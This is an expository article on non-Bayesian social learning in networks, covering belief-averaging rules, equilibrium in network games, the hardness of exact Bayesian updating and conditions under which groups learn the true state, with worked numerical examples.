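# Non-Bayesian Social Learning in Networks and How Agents Reach a Common Equilibrium

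## Agents, networks, games and equilibrium

In models of non-Bayesian social learning, members of a network form beliefs about an unknown fact by combining their own observations with their neighbors' current beliefs. They use a simple rule, such as a weighted average. The statistician Morris DeGroot published the best-known rule in 1974. Economists, engineers and computer scientists have since worked out when groups that follow such rules reach agreement, and when what they agree on is true. Newer models place the learners in a game, where each one's best choice depends on the unknown fact and on the others' choices.

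In a stock market, for example, nobody knows the true value of a stock. Traders see how their own trades turn out, hear the views of a few others, and have to decide how much to hold, knowing that the result depends partly on what everyone else does. Huang, Lei and Hong (2023), in *Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning for Games with Incomplete Information*, point out that there may be no central system to collect what all the traders know, so the traders have to estimate the value from local information. Eksin and Ribeiro (2016), in *Distributed Fictitious Play for Optimal Behavior of Multi-Agent Systems with Incomplete Information*, simulate fifty robots with a similar problem. The robots' goal is to head in a target direction and also to move together. Each starts with one noisy reading of the direction, typically about 20 degrees off, and can observe only the robots it is linked to.

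Can agents who know this little and use simple rules come to hold the same belief? Will that belief be right? Will their choices form an equilibrium?

### Networks and weights

*Non-Bayesian social learning* (Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues, 2012) describes a network as a set of agents joined by directed links. A link from agent *j* to agent *i* means that *j* is a neighbour of *i* and that *i* can see *j*'s current belief. If agents 1, 2 and 3 are on a line with two-way links, agent 2 has two neighbours, and agents 1 and 3 each have only agent 2 as a neighbour.

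A network is strongly connected if every agent can be reached from every other along directed links. The line is strongly connected because information can pass between agents 1 and 3 through agent 2. If agent 2 stops listening to agent 3, while agent 3 still listens to agent 2, every agent still has a link to another. But the network is no longer strongly connected, because nothing agent 3 learns can reach the other two.

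The weight matrix is the table of weights that each agent puts on itself and on its neighbours. One possible matrix for the line:

| | on agent 1 | on agent 2 | on agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 puts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 puts | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Agent 3 puts | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each row sums to one, so a weighted average of probabilities is again a probability. The columns sum to 3/4, 3/2 and 3/4, so agent 2 receives twice as much total weight as agent 1 or agent 3. If the agents only average repeatedly, the final result is 1/2 of agent 2's starting view plus 1/4 of each other agent's. These long-run shares are the agents' influence weights.

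If the columns also sum to one, the matrix is doubly stochastic and all influence weights are equal. On the line, this happens when each end agent puts weight 2/3 on itself and 1/3 on agent 2, who puts 1/3 on everybody. Huang and colleagues assume a doubly stochastic matrix, while Jadbabaie and colleagues do not and allow some agents to be far more persuasive than others without being better informed.

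### States, signals and beliefs

The state, which game theorists often call the parameter, is the unknown fact, one of finitely many possibilities. For example, it could be 0 if a stock's true value is low and 1 if it is high. A signal is a private noisy observation whose distribution depends on the state, such as a reading of 0 or 1 that matches the state 70% of the time. A belief is a probability distribution over the states. With two states, it can be written as a single number, the probability *p* that the agent gives to state 1.

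Bayes' rule tells an agent how to revise a belief after a signal, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds on state 1 = old odds × (chance of this signal in state 1 ÷ chance of it in state 0)

An agent who starts at *p* = 0.5 has odds of 1. A reading of 1 multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, which gives *p* = 0.7. A second reading of 1 brings the odds to 49/9, or *p* ≈ 0.845. If the third reading is a 0, it multiplies the odds by 3/7, and *p* returns to 0.7. Each 1 therefore adds ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847 to the log-odds, and each 0 subtracts the same amount.

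How fast does such evidence accumulate? Suppose the state is 1. Then 70% of readings add 0.847 and 30% subtract it, so that the average gain per reading is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.7) = 0.4 × ln(7/3) ≈ 0.339.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the signal's distribution in the true state and its distribution in the rival state, which here is the mirror image of the first. Ten readings add about 3.39 to the log-odds on average, and log-odds of 3.39 mean odds of roughly 30 to 1. The divergence is zero when the signal has the same distribution in both states. An agent with such a signal can't learn which state is true from its own observations, however many it makes, and has to learn it from others.

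In Huang and colleagues' game model, each agent's signal is its own realised cost, and the distribution of that cost depends on what every agent plays. An agent may therefore be able to distinguish two states under one pattern of play but not under another.

Bayesian updating is much harder with neighbours' beliefs than with an agent's own signals, because the agent would have to work out which observations each belief is based on and which of those it has already counted. Non-Bayesian rules skip this step.

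### Best response, Nash equilibrium and the running game

In a game, each agent picks a strategy, and its cost depends on that strategy, the others' strategies and the state. A strategy profile lists every agent's strategy. A best response is a strategy with the lowest expected cost given the agent's belief about the state and what the others do. For example, if everyone else drives on the left, the best response is to drive on the left. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no agent can lower its expected cost by changing only its own strategy. Everyone driving on the left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right.

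Call the following the running game. Agents 1, 2 and 3 stand on the line. The state is 0 or 1. Each agent picks a number *x* between 0 and 1, and pays

½(*x* − state)² + ½(*x* − average of the other two)².

Each agent gives equal weight to matching the truth and matching the others. Agent 1's cost depends on agent 3's action even though the two are not linked, because the links here determine only who observes whom.

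Let agent 1 give probability *p* to state 1, and write *m* for the average action of agents 2 and 3. The state's expected value is then *p*, and agent 1's expected cost is

½(*x* − *p*)² + ½*p*(1 − *p*) + ½(*x* − *m*)².

The middle term does not depend on *x*. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives (*x* − *p*) + (*x* − *m*) = 0, or

*x* = ½(*p* + *m*).

An agent's best response is the mean of *p*, the probability it assigns to state 1, and *m*, the average action of the others. If *p* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.5, the agent should play 0.6. An agent that is unsure of *m* uses its expected value instead.

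Now suppose that all three agents hold the same *p*. In equilibrium every action is a best response, so *x*₁ = ½*p* + ¼(*x*₂ + *x*₃) and *x*₂ = ½*p* + ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₃). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *x*₁ − *x*₂ = −¼(*x*₁ − *x*₂), which is possible only if *x*₁ = *x*₂. The same argument shows that *x*₃ = *x*₁. If every agent plays *x*, then *x* = ½*p* + ½*x*, so *x* = *p*. The only equilibrium is therefore everyone playing *p*. No agent gains by randomising, because the cost curve has a single lowest point.

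A more general test also shows that the running game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. According to *Distributed Omniscient Observers for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this holds for any game whose game mapping, the list of slopes of each player's cost with respect to its own action, is strongly monotone. Roughly, when the players' actions change, the slopes must change in the same overall direction and by at least a fixed proportion. In the running game, the matrix of slope changes has 2 on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else. Its smallest eigenvalue is 1, which is positive, so the mapping is strongly monotone.

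Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, used this kind of payoff, building on Keynes's comparison of investing to a beauty contest in which the judges try to guess each other's votes. Their best response puts weight 1 − *r* on the expected state and *r* on the expected average action, and the running game is the case *r* = ½. The robots of Eksin and Ribeiro have the same two motives, with adjustable relative importance. Murayama (2025), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, lets the motive to match others' actions differ from pair to pair, as it does for firms that set prices with their own suppliers and distributors in mind. The equilibrium in linear strategies is still unique, provided that each agent puts some weight on the state.

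If agents 1, 2 and 3 hold different beliefs, with probabilities 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and each responds to the others' actual actions without revising its belief, their actions settle at 0.58, 0.5 and 0.42. The agents' wish to match one another brings their actions closer together but does not make them equal.

Morris and Shin solve the case of fully rational agents. If everyone sees only the same public signal, everyone plays the value it indicates, as in the running game with a shared *p*. If each agent also has a private signal of equal precision, and *r* is still ½, the equilibrium weight on the public signal is 2/3. An agent who cared only about the state would give it 1/2. The weight is higher in equilibrium because the public signal also helps agents predict what others will do. In the two-state example of *Web Appendix for "Social Value of Public Information"* (2002), players ignore their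 private signals altogether as *r* approaches one.

Solutions of this kind are Bayesian Nash equilibria, and finding them requires knowing everyone's payoffs and who has observed what. For this reason, Eksin and Ribeiro instead aim for a Nash equilibrium of the simpler game in which all agents share the belief they eventually converge to.

### What the agents do not know

An agent may not know the state, and it may also be unable to see what others do. In the running game, agent 1 sees at most agent 2's action, but its best response also depends on agent 3's. Control engineers call this partial-decision information. In *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026), agents may need to estimate the decisions of non-neighbours to work out which way to adjust their own. Agents often face both problems at once. *Bayesian Quadratic Network Game Filters*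 (2013) covers games in which an agent knows neither the state nor the others' current actions, and observes only what its neighbours do.

McBride (2005) illustrates the role of the network with the example of Anna, who is thinking of buying a risky asset. Her friend Bob has heard from others that it is too risky. She could ask Zachary for a second opinion, but she does not know what he knows, or whether he knows anything about the asset.

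Real people are often in Anna's position. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Breza, Chandrasekhar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2018) asked 4,554 people in 75 villages whether randomly chosen pairs of households in their own village had financial, social or informational ties. About 46% could not offer a guess, and each extra step between a respondent and the pair raised the chance of a wrong answer by ten percentage points. The assumption that each agent knows the full network is therefore doubtful, even in villages, where one might expect people to know each other's business. Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006) drop this assumption in *Network Games* and study players who know only part of the structure. Under the rule of Jadbabaie and colleagues, agents don't need to know the network's structure, because each uses only its own signal and the average belief in its neighbourhood.

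### Same belief, same action, same equilibrium

"Reaching agreement" can mean several things in this literature, and a proof of one is not a proof of the others.

The agents may come to hold the same belief, which Huang and colleagues call a common belief. "Shared limit belief" is a safer name, because in epistemic game theory a common belief is one that everyone holds, everyone believes the others hold, and so on without end. A shared limit belief can be false, and Huang and colleagues use a separate theorem, with an extra assumption about the signals, to show that theirs is true. In the running game, three agents who all settle on *p* = 0.7 will all play 0.7, and none of them has a reason to change its action. If the state is 0, each has a loss of 0.245, while agents in an informed group would have no loss.

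Agents may also come to take the same action, though this need not follow from everyone learning the state. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) studies a game with a safe action, which always pays nothing, and a risky one, which pays off only if the state is high and all of an agent's neighbours also take the risk. Every agent gets one signal and sees all the signals within a distance *r* on the network. As *r* grows, every agent becomes almost certain of the state. Yet on an infinite line, if the potential loss is large enough relative to the gain, everyone plays safe however large *r* is.

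On the line, adjacent agents see windows of signals shifted by one place, so each sees exactly one signal that the other does not. Because of this difference, an agent whose evidence is only just good enough cannot be confident that its neighbour's is too, and plays safe. Agents with slightly better evidence then also have reason to doubt their neighbours, and the doubt spreads along the line until nobody takes the risk. On a two-dimensional grid, the number of unshared signals grows with *r*, so their average becomes predictable, and there are equilibria in which agents take the risk in the high state with high probability. In the running game, a small doubt about the others shifts the best response by only half as much, whereas in the risky game it can switch the action from risky to safe.

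Finally, the agents may need to settle on one equilibrium in which their actions differ. Eksin and Ribeiro give five robots the task of covering five targets. A robot earns a reward only if it is alone on its target, so the worst outcome is for all the robots to choose the same one. Any assignment of one robot to each target is a Nash equilibrium, since a robot that switches moves to an occupied target and earns nothing. There are 120 such equilibria, and the robots have to choose the same one. Suppose one equilibrium sends every robot to the target with its own number, and another swaps the targets of robots 2 and 5. If robot 2 follows the first and robot 5 follows the second, both go to target 2, and target 5 stays uncovered.

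## How agents combine their neighbours' beliefs

Each agent must first combine several beliefs into one, whatever kind of agreement the group is trying to reach. For example, an agent whose two neighbours report beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5 needs a single belief of its own to act on. Bayes' rule would give the ideal answer if the agent could avoid counting the same evidence twice.

### One signal, two paths

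In *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, Dasaratha and He (2019) compare two networks in which four agents each act once, in order. In both, agents 2 and 3 see agent 1's belief, and agent 4 sees the beliefs of agents 2 and 3. Agent 4 also sees agent 1's belief in the "shield" network, but not in the "diamond" network.

Suppose that, with the 70% readings from the stock example, agent 1 reads a 1 while agents 2 and 3 each read a 0. Agent 1's log-odds on state 1 are 0.847. Agents 2 and 3 each start from that figure and subtract 0.847 for their own reading, so both end at zero, which is a belief of 0.5. An agent who saw all three readings, which are two to one against state 1, would have log-odds of −0.847 and a belief of 0.3. If agent 4, which has no reading of its own yet, adds up the log-odds of agents 2 and 3, it gets zero because it counts agent 1's reading twice.

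In the shield, agent 4 can correct this by subtracting agent 1's log-odds, which gives 0 + 0 − 0.847 = −0.847. With the other two beliefs fixed, the more confident agent 1 is in state 1, the less confident agent 4 should be. Economists call this anti-imitation.

In the diamond, agent 4 has no separate report of agent 1's signal to subtract. If both neighbours hold a belief of 0.5, agent 1 could have read a 1 and the neighbours a 0, or the reverse. The two cases together have the same probability, 0.21, in either state, so the correct Bayesian belief is 0.5 and the information in those signals is lost. Dasaratha and He solve the problem for normally distributed signals. Agent 4 does best to multiply each neighbour's log-odds by 2/3, which overweights agent 1's signal (4/3) and underweights the neighbours' own signals (2/3 each). Counting its own signal, agent 4 ends up as accurate as someone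 with 3⅔ independent signals instead of four.

That loss is small, but it grows quickly with the number of neighbours. By the same formula, *N* neighbours who share one unseen predecessor are together worth 4*N*/(*N* + 1) signals, so a hundred are worth 3.96 signals, although their beliefs draw on 101. Dasaratha and He applied their method to Facebook friendships among students at several universities and found that between 25% and 74% of the available signals were lost, depending on the university.

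Repeated communication can lead agents to count the same evidence twice, even when they are connected in a simple line. Agent 1 tells agent 2 its belief, agent 2 takes it into account, and agent 2's next report then partly reflects agent 1's own evidence. According to *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2018), a Bayesian agent must therefore remember every past report to identify what is new.

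### The cost of exact updating

In *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) study how much computation Bayesian reasoning takes when agents each receive one private signal and then communicate in rounds. In every round, each agent announces which of two states it thinks is more likely or, in another version of the model, its full belief. All agents know the network and the signal distributions.

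A Bayesian agent can easily compute its belief in the first two rounds, because each neighbour's first announcement reveals that neighbour's signal and the agent only has to add up the log-odds. In the next round, computing the belief is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists think have none.

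The proof encodes vertex cover, a problem known to be hard, in a network. In a set of points joined by lines, a vertex cover is a choice of points that touches every line, and it is hard to tell whether a small cover exists. Hązła and colleagues place one agent on each point and one on each line. Each point agent gets a signal of 0 or 1. Each line agent sees the two point agents at its ends and announces 1 if at least one has a signal of 1. Another agent, the observer, sees every line agent announce 1, and so knows that the points with signal 1 form a cover, but not how many there are. If every possible cover contains nearly all the points, nearly all the signals were 1, which is strong evidence for state 1. If a much smaller cover exists, probably fewer signals were 1, and the evidence is weaker. One extra agent supplies enough evidence for state 0 to outweigh the weaker evidence but not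 the stronger.

The observer's correct belief is then almost 1 in one case and almost 0 in the other. Even a very rough approximation of the belief would therefore solve the puzzle, so approximating is as hard as calculating exactly. A follow-up paper, *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018), strengthens the result for announced guesses. It shows that the task is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE goes well beyond NP. For agents who announce exact beliefs, the paper shows that the task is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle, not just finding one.

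These are worst-case results. The networks are built to make the calculation hard, and the signals that make it hard arise in them with exponentially small probability. The calculation is fast if each agent directly observes everyone whose announcements reach it indirectly, as in the shield. It is also fast when signals are normally distributed and agents reveal their beliefs. Dasaratha and He could handle some networks with more than 20,000 students. For the general case, the method that Hązła and colleagues describe in the 2017 paper checks every combination of signals that might have occurred. With twenty agents and yes-or-no signals, the bound on its running time includes a factor of 2³⁹, or about 550 billion.

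*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) shows that the Bayes-optimal choice can be intractable even for a single decision-maker with few actions, states and signals, if the signal is hard enough to interpret. A Bayesian in a network also needs to know who talks to whom, which even the villagers surveyed by Breza and colleagues often did not. These difficulties are a good reason to study simpler rules, but they do not determine which one.

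### The rules

The rules below all assume what Molavi and colleagues call imperfect recall, meaning that an agent treats its neighbours' current beliefs as a full summary of everything they have learned and ignores their earlier reports. Here, *b*ⱼ(θ) is the probability that agent *j* currently gives to state θ, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i* puts on agent *j*. The sums and products run over agent *i* and its neighbours.

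DeGroot's **linear rule** is a weighted average:

new *b*ᵢ(θ) = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *b*ⱼ(θ).

In DeGroot's model agents get one observation at the start and then only average, so Bayes' rule plays no further part. Jadbabaie and colleagues add a stream of private signals. In their **2012 rule**, an agent first applies Bayes' rule to its own belief and newest signal, and then averages the result with its neighbours' beliefs from the previous period:

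new *b*ᵢ(θ) = *a*ᵢᵢ × (own belief in θ after Bayes' rule) + Σ *a*ᵢⱼ *b*ⱼ(θ), summed over the neighbours only.

If no new signals arrive, the update rule is DeGroot's. If the agent puts all the weight on itself, the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating, as Molavi and Jadbabaie (2011) point out in *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning*.

The **log-linear rule** replaces the arithmetic average with a geometric one. The agent raises each *b*ⱼ(θ) to the power *a*ᵢⱼ, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. This is easier to follow in log-odds, because the agent just averages them:

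new log-odds = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ × (log-odds of agent *j*).

The **harmonic rule** uses the harmonic mean, 1 ÷ Σⱼ (*a*ᵢⱼ ÷ *b*ⱼ(θ)), and again rescales.

*A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019) replaces averaging with a **minimum rule**. Each agent keeps two beliefs, one private and one shared. It forms the private belief by applying Bayes' rule to its own signals alone. To update the shared belief, it takes, for each state, the smallest probability among its private belief, its own previous shared belief and its neighbours' shared beliefs, then rescales the results to sum to one. An agent whose signals can rule out a false state will do so in its private belief, whatever its neighbours think, and the minimum rule is meant to spread that low probability through the network.

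Models also differ in when agents apply Bayes' rule. In Molavi and colleagues' models, agents combine beliefs first and then apply Bayes' rule to the result, whether the combination rule is linear or log-linear. In *Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks* (Kayaalp and Sayed, 2023), agents apply Bayes' rule first, share their updated beliefs, and then combine them with the log-linear rule.

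Suppose agents 1 and 2 both start at 0.5, agent 1 reads a 1, agent 2 reads a 0, and agent 1 weights the two of them equally. If they combine beliefs before using their readings, agent 1 stays at 0.5, and its reading then raises its belief to 0.7. If they use their readings first, agent 1 combines 0.7 with 0.3 and gets 0.5. Both procedures alternate the same two steps, so agents who start from a common belief go through the same sequence, and the results differ because they are taken at different points in the round. The 2012 rule is a different process because it mixes the agent's updated belief with its neighbours' old ones, which here gives ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.6.

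### Combining 0.9 and 0.5

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two beliefs, which assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to state 1. This example leaves out new signals to compare the combining steps alone. For the minimum rule, that means assuming the agent's private belief is not the lowest for either state.

| Rule | Figure for state 1 | Figure for state 0 | Belief in state 1 after rescaling |
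|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.70 |
| Log-linear | 0.671 | 0.224 | 0.75 |
| Harmonic | 0.643 | 0.167 | 0.79 |
| Minimum | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.83 |

Most of the difference comes from state 0. The two beliefs in state 1 are 0.9 and 0.5, less than a factor of two apart, so the choice of average has a modest effect. The beliefs in state 0 are 0.1 and 0.5, a factor of five apart. Their arithmetic mean is 0.3. The other rules give values closer to 0.1, and the minimum rule gives 0.1 itself. Rules further down the table give more weight to whoever has come closest to ruling a state out.

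This makes the lower rules quick to follow both experts and people who are wrongly certain. If the 0.9 becomes 0.99, the linear rule moves only to 0.745, but the log-linear rule gives 0.91, the harmonic 0.97 and the minimum 0.98. At a belief of exactly 1, the linear rule gives 0.75 and the others give 1, which the agent can never revise. For this reason, the models assume that everyone starts by giving every state a positive probability. Mitra and colleagues also design a variant of their rule that withstands agents who deliberately spread misinformation.

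None of the four results matches the Bayesian answer. If both neighbours started at 0.5, the one still at 0.5 has learned nothing on balance and the other has evidence worth odds of 9 to 1, so the right answer is 0.9. The rules give lower numbers because their weights sum to one. Giving each neighbour a weight of 1 in the log-linear rule would produce 0.9 here. With two neighbours who both say 0.9, it would produce 0.988, which is right if their evidence is separate but badly overconfident if their evidence is the same. Weights of one half give 0.9 in either case. Averaging therefore guards against double counting within a round, but it undercounts independent evidence.

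### The axioms, and what they ask of a person

Molavi and colleagues look for reasons other than convenience to prefer one average to another. They start from restrictions on behaviour and work out which rules satisfy them. Their theorems concern the combining step and require at least three states. For example, a committee might have to decide whether a project will work (W), fail for technical reasons (T) or fail on cost (C).

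Under imperfect recall, a committee member uses only colleagues' current beliefs. If a colleague reported a belief of 0.7 last week and reports 0.7 today, the member cannot compare the two and conclude that the colleague has learned nothing new.

Label neutrality requires that swapping the names of the states swaps them in an agent's combined beliefs and changes nothing else. A member who accepts good news about the project more readily than bad news violates this axiom.

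Monotonicity requires a member's belief in W to rise whenever a colleague's belief in W rises and that colleague's belief in every other state stays level or falls. This rules out contrarians, who would respond by lowering their belief in W.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the member's comparison of two states, W and T, depend only on how the colleagues compare those two, and not on what anyone thinks about a third state, C. Suppose one colleague's probabilities for W, T and C are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another's are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. The first thinks W three times as likely as T, and the second thinks the reverse. With equal weights, the member should find W and T equally likely, and does so under the log-linear rule. The linear rule gives W 0.325 and T 0.175, almost two to one in favour of W, because the second colleague is nearly convinced of C and has too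 little probability left for W and T to affect the comparison much.

Molavi and colleagues prove that any rule satisfying these four axioms is log-linear, with positive weights that may change over time.

DeGroot's rule comes from replacing IIA with separability, which requires the member's belief in W to depend only on how much probability the colleagues give to W. If the second colleague moves probability from C to T until both are at 0.475, and leaves W at 0.05, the member's belief in W must not change. It stays at 0.325 under the linear rule but drops from 0.232 to 0.219 under the log-linear rule. Separability is easy to follow because a person need only remember one number per colleague, but it discards the evidence contained in comparisons between W, C and T.

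Imperfect recall looks like the least plausible of the axioms, at least in a small group. People notice when a friend changes their mind, and often learn more from the change than from the opinion. It is also the only axiom that separates these agents from Bayesians. Molavi and colleagues show that Bayesian agents satisfy the other three, and follow their own log-linear formula, in networks where an agent directly observes anyone whose information can reach it by two independent paths. The Bayesian formula, however, includes all past reports, some with negative weights to cancel repeated information, as in the shield.

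The defence of the axiom is that exact updating is so hard because agents must track everything. That argument is strong for a large network but weak for two people talking, who can easily compare today's report with yesterday's. The theorem does not cover an agent who remembers a report or two, a case between the two extremes.

### Logarithmic curvature

Two of the averages can be justified by axioms, but they belong to a larger family that includes rules between and beyond them. Molavi and colleagues place these rules on a single scale. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) uses that scale to describe how individual agents combine their neighbours' beliefs.

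Let ψ be the function that turns the neighbours' probabilities for one state, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, into a single figure before rescaling. The influence *e*ⱼ of neighbour *j* is the percentage by which ψ rises when *x*ⱼ rises by 1%. Logarithmic curvature measures how one neighbour's influence changes when another neighbour's belief changes:

κ = −(change in *e*ⱼ per unit rise in log *x*ₖ) ÷ (*e*ⱼ × *e*ₖ).

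If κ is zero, neighbour *j*'s influence does not depend on what *k* believes. If κ is positive, a rise in *k*'s belief reduces *j*'s influence, so the combined belief leans towards neighbours who give the state a higher probability. If κ is negative, it leans towards those who give the state a lower probability.

The linear, log-linear and harmonic rules are all power means, in which ψ is the sum of the terms *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ^ρ, raised to the power 1/ρ. Neighbour *j*'s influence *e*ⱼ is its share of that sum, *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ^ρ ÷ Σ *a*ₖ*x*ₖ^ρ. The derivative of this share with respect to log *x*ₖ, for another neighbour *k*, is −ρ*e*ⱼ*e*ₖ, so the curvature is ρ. It is 1 for the linear rule, −1 for the harmonic rule, and 0 for the log-linear rule, which is the limit as ρ goes to 0. The minimum function is the limit as ρ goes to −∞, and convergence is quick, with ρ = −2 already combining 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.82.

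In the example, the sign determines which neighbour has more influence. The confident neighbour assigns state 0 a probability of 0.1, and the undecided one assigns it 0.5. Under the linear rule, the undecided neighbour has five sixths of the influence on the combined belief in state 0 because it gives that state more probability. Under the harmonic rule, the confident neighbour has five sixths. An agent with no opinion can therefore considerably slow a linear averager's learning by assigning every state a moderate probability.

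Oukaci and colleagues also prove that every smooth rule that meets their other conditions and has curvature between −1 and 1 is equivalent to a log-linear rule whose weights depend on the current beliefs. In the example, the weight on the confident neighbour's log-odds is about 0.39 under the linear rule, 0.50 under the log-linear rule and 0.61 under the harmonic rule. The linear and harmonic weights add up to one because taking reciprocals of the inputs and the output turns one rule into the other and flips the sign of the curvature.

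The range from −1 to 1 also matters for whether groups find the truth, as do further conditions on the network and the signals. Oukaci and colleagues let curvature differ between people and change over time. In their simulated committee, engineers use the harmonic rule, economists the log-linear rule and managers the linear rule. In some runs, a meeting in period 10 switches everyone to the harmonic rule.

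## When all agents learn the same true state

Agents who keep averaging their beliefs over a connected network usually end up close to agreement, but only signals move them towards the truth. Whether a group learns the true state therefore depends on the information in its signals and on how the network and the combination rule affect that information.

### The 2012 theorem

Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that under their 2012 rule every agent's belief in the true state converges to 1, with probability one, if four conditions hold:

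1. The network is strongly connected.
2. Every agent puts some weight on its own updated belief.
3. At least one agent starts with a positive belief in the true state.
4. For every false state, at least one agent's signals have a different distribution in that state than in the true one. This is collective identifiability.

The group can learn the true state even if its most persuasive agents are the worst informed. In one example, seven agents sit in a ring and each listens only to the next. There are seven false states, and agent *i* can distinguish only the *i*-th from the true state. All seven agents learn the true state in the ring, though none could do so alone.

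The proof tracks the influence-weighted average of the agents' beliefs in the true state. Suppose state 1 is true, and an agent who gives it probability 0.5 is about to see a signal that is correct 70% of the time. The agent's belief will become 0.7 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3, which is 0.58 on average. Signals therefore move beliefs towards the truth on average, and combining beliefs across neighbours leaves the influence-weighted average unchanged. That average can't exceed 1, so it must converge, which it can do only if signals stop moving beliefs. Each agent must therefore come to predict its own signals correctly. The proof by Jadbabaie and colleagues requires correct predictions of whole sequences of signals, because a mixture of false states can sometimes predict the next signal correctly.

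If the true state is 1, an agent whose signals distinguish state 0 from state 1 can predict those signals correctly only if it assigns zero probability to state 0. Its belief in state 0 is a weighted average that includes its neighbours' beliefs, so it can stay at zero only if theirs are also zero. The same applies to the neighbours' neighbours and, in a strongly connected network, to every agent.

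Without strong connectivity, the last step fails. Jadbabaie and colleagues give the example of an agent 1 whose signals reveal the state outright and an agent 2 who has no information and does not listen to anyone. Suppose agent 1 puts weight 1/4 on agent 2, whose belief stays at 0.5. Each signal takes agent 1's belief in the false state to 0, but combining it with agent 2's belief raises it to 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.125, and this repeats every round. If agent 1 ignored agent 2, it would be certain after one signal.

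Signals enter the 2012 rule only through the weight each agent puts on its own updated belief. If this weight were zero for every agent, they would just keep averaging their starting beliefs.

Collective identifiability depends on what each agent's signals reveal separately. Suppose two agents each see heads or tails with equal probability. In one state their coins always match, and in the other they never do. Anyone who saw both coins would know the state after one round. But each agent sees heads half the time in either state, so neither learns anything from its own coin, and sharing beliefs cannot help. The agents agree and assign the right probabilities to their own coins, but they don't find out which state is true.

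The condition on starting beliefs is weak because the rule is linear. An agent that gives the true state zero probability will give it positive probability as soon as it averages in the belief of a neighbour who already does. Bayesian and log-linear agents can never raise a belief from zero, so results for them require everyone to start with a positive belief in every state.

### A proof in log-odds

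The log-linear rule allows a shorter proof, which also gives the speed of learning. Fix one false state, and let *x*ᵢ be agent *i*'s log-odds on the true state against it. If agents combine beliefs first and then apply Bayes' rule, the update is

new *x*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ + *y*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is the evidence in agent *i*'s newest signal, measured in log-odds. Its average is the signal's KL divergence, which is 0.339 for a 70% reading. For an uninformative signal, *y* is always zero.

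One example is the line of three agents with doubly stochastic weights. Each end agent puts 2/3 on itself and 1/3 on agent 2, while agent 2 puts 1/3 on each agent. Only agent 1 gets 70% readings, and the other two get uninformative signals. All three start with a belief of 0.5, so their log-odds start at zero.

The combining step does not change the average of the three log-odds, because the columns of the weight matrix sum to one. Each round therefore adds only one third of agent 1's new evidence to the average. By the law of large numbers, the average grows by 0.339 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.113 a round in the long run.

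On this line, each combining step shrinks the agents' deviations from that average by at least a third, and each new reading adds only a limited amount, so no agent is ever more than about 2.1 away from it. This gap divided by the number of rounds goes to zero, so every agent's log-odds grow at 0.113 a round in the long run. Each agent's belief in the false state therefore falls towards zero exponentially fast.

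Molavi and colleagues use the same argument for any strongly connected network, with influence weights in place of the equal thirds. If *v*ⱼ is agent *j*'s influence weight, each agent's log-odds against a given false state grow at the rate

Σⱼ *v*ⱼ × (KL divergence of agent *j*'s signals).

In a strongly connected network every influence weight is positive, so agents reject a false state at a positive rate if at least one of them can distinguish it from the true state. With several false states, learning is only as fast as the rejection of the one that is hardest to rule out. Under this rule, each agent adds its own signal at full strength after the combining step, so no agent can discard its signal. Kayaalp and Sayed's version of the model requires only that at least one agent keep some weight on itself.

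On the line, agent 1's average log-odds settle at a constant 0.68 above agent 2's, and agent 2's at 0.34 above agent 3's, which puts agent 3 nine rounds behind agent 1. After 30 rounds, the average log-odds are 3.95, 3.28 and 2.94, or beliefs of about 0.98, 0.96 and 0.95. If agent 1 had ignored the others, its average log-odds would have reached 10.2, the same as for someone who saw all the signals, since the other two agents' signals are uninformative.

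Listening to the others therefore makes agent 1 learn a third as fast as it would alone. When the weights sum to one, averaging divides the evidence among the agents instead of giving each a full copy. Agent 2 weights all three agents equally, so its log-odds are always a third of the evidence that agent 1 had collected by the previous round. Agent 2 favors the same state as someone who had seen all that evidence, but is less sure.

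The speed of learning also depends on which agent has the informative signals. Under the line's other weight matrix, the influence weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Everyone learns at a rate of 0.085 per round if agent 1 has the informative signals, and 0.169 if agent 2 has them.

### How fast a group can learn

The minimum rule of Mitra and colleagues is faster because agent 2 adopts agent 1's low probability for state 0 within a round, and agent 3 does so a round later, without averaging it with higher values. All three then learn at the rate of the best-informed agent.

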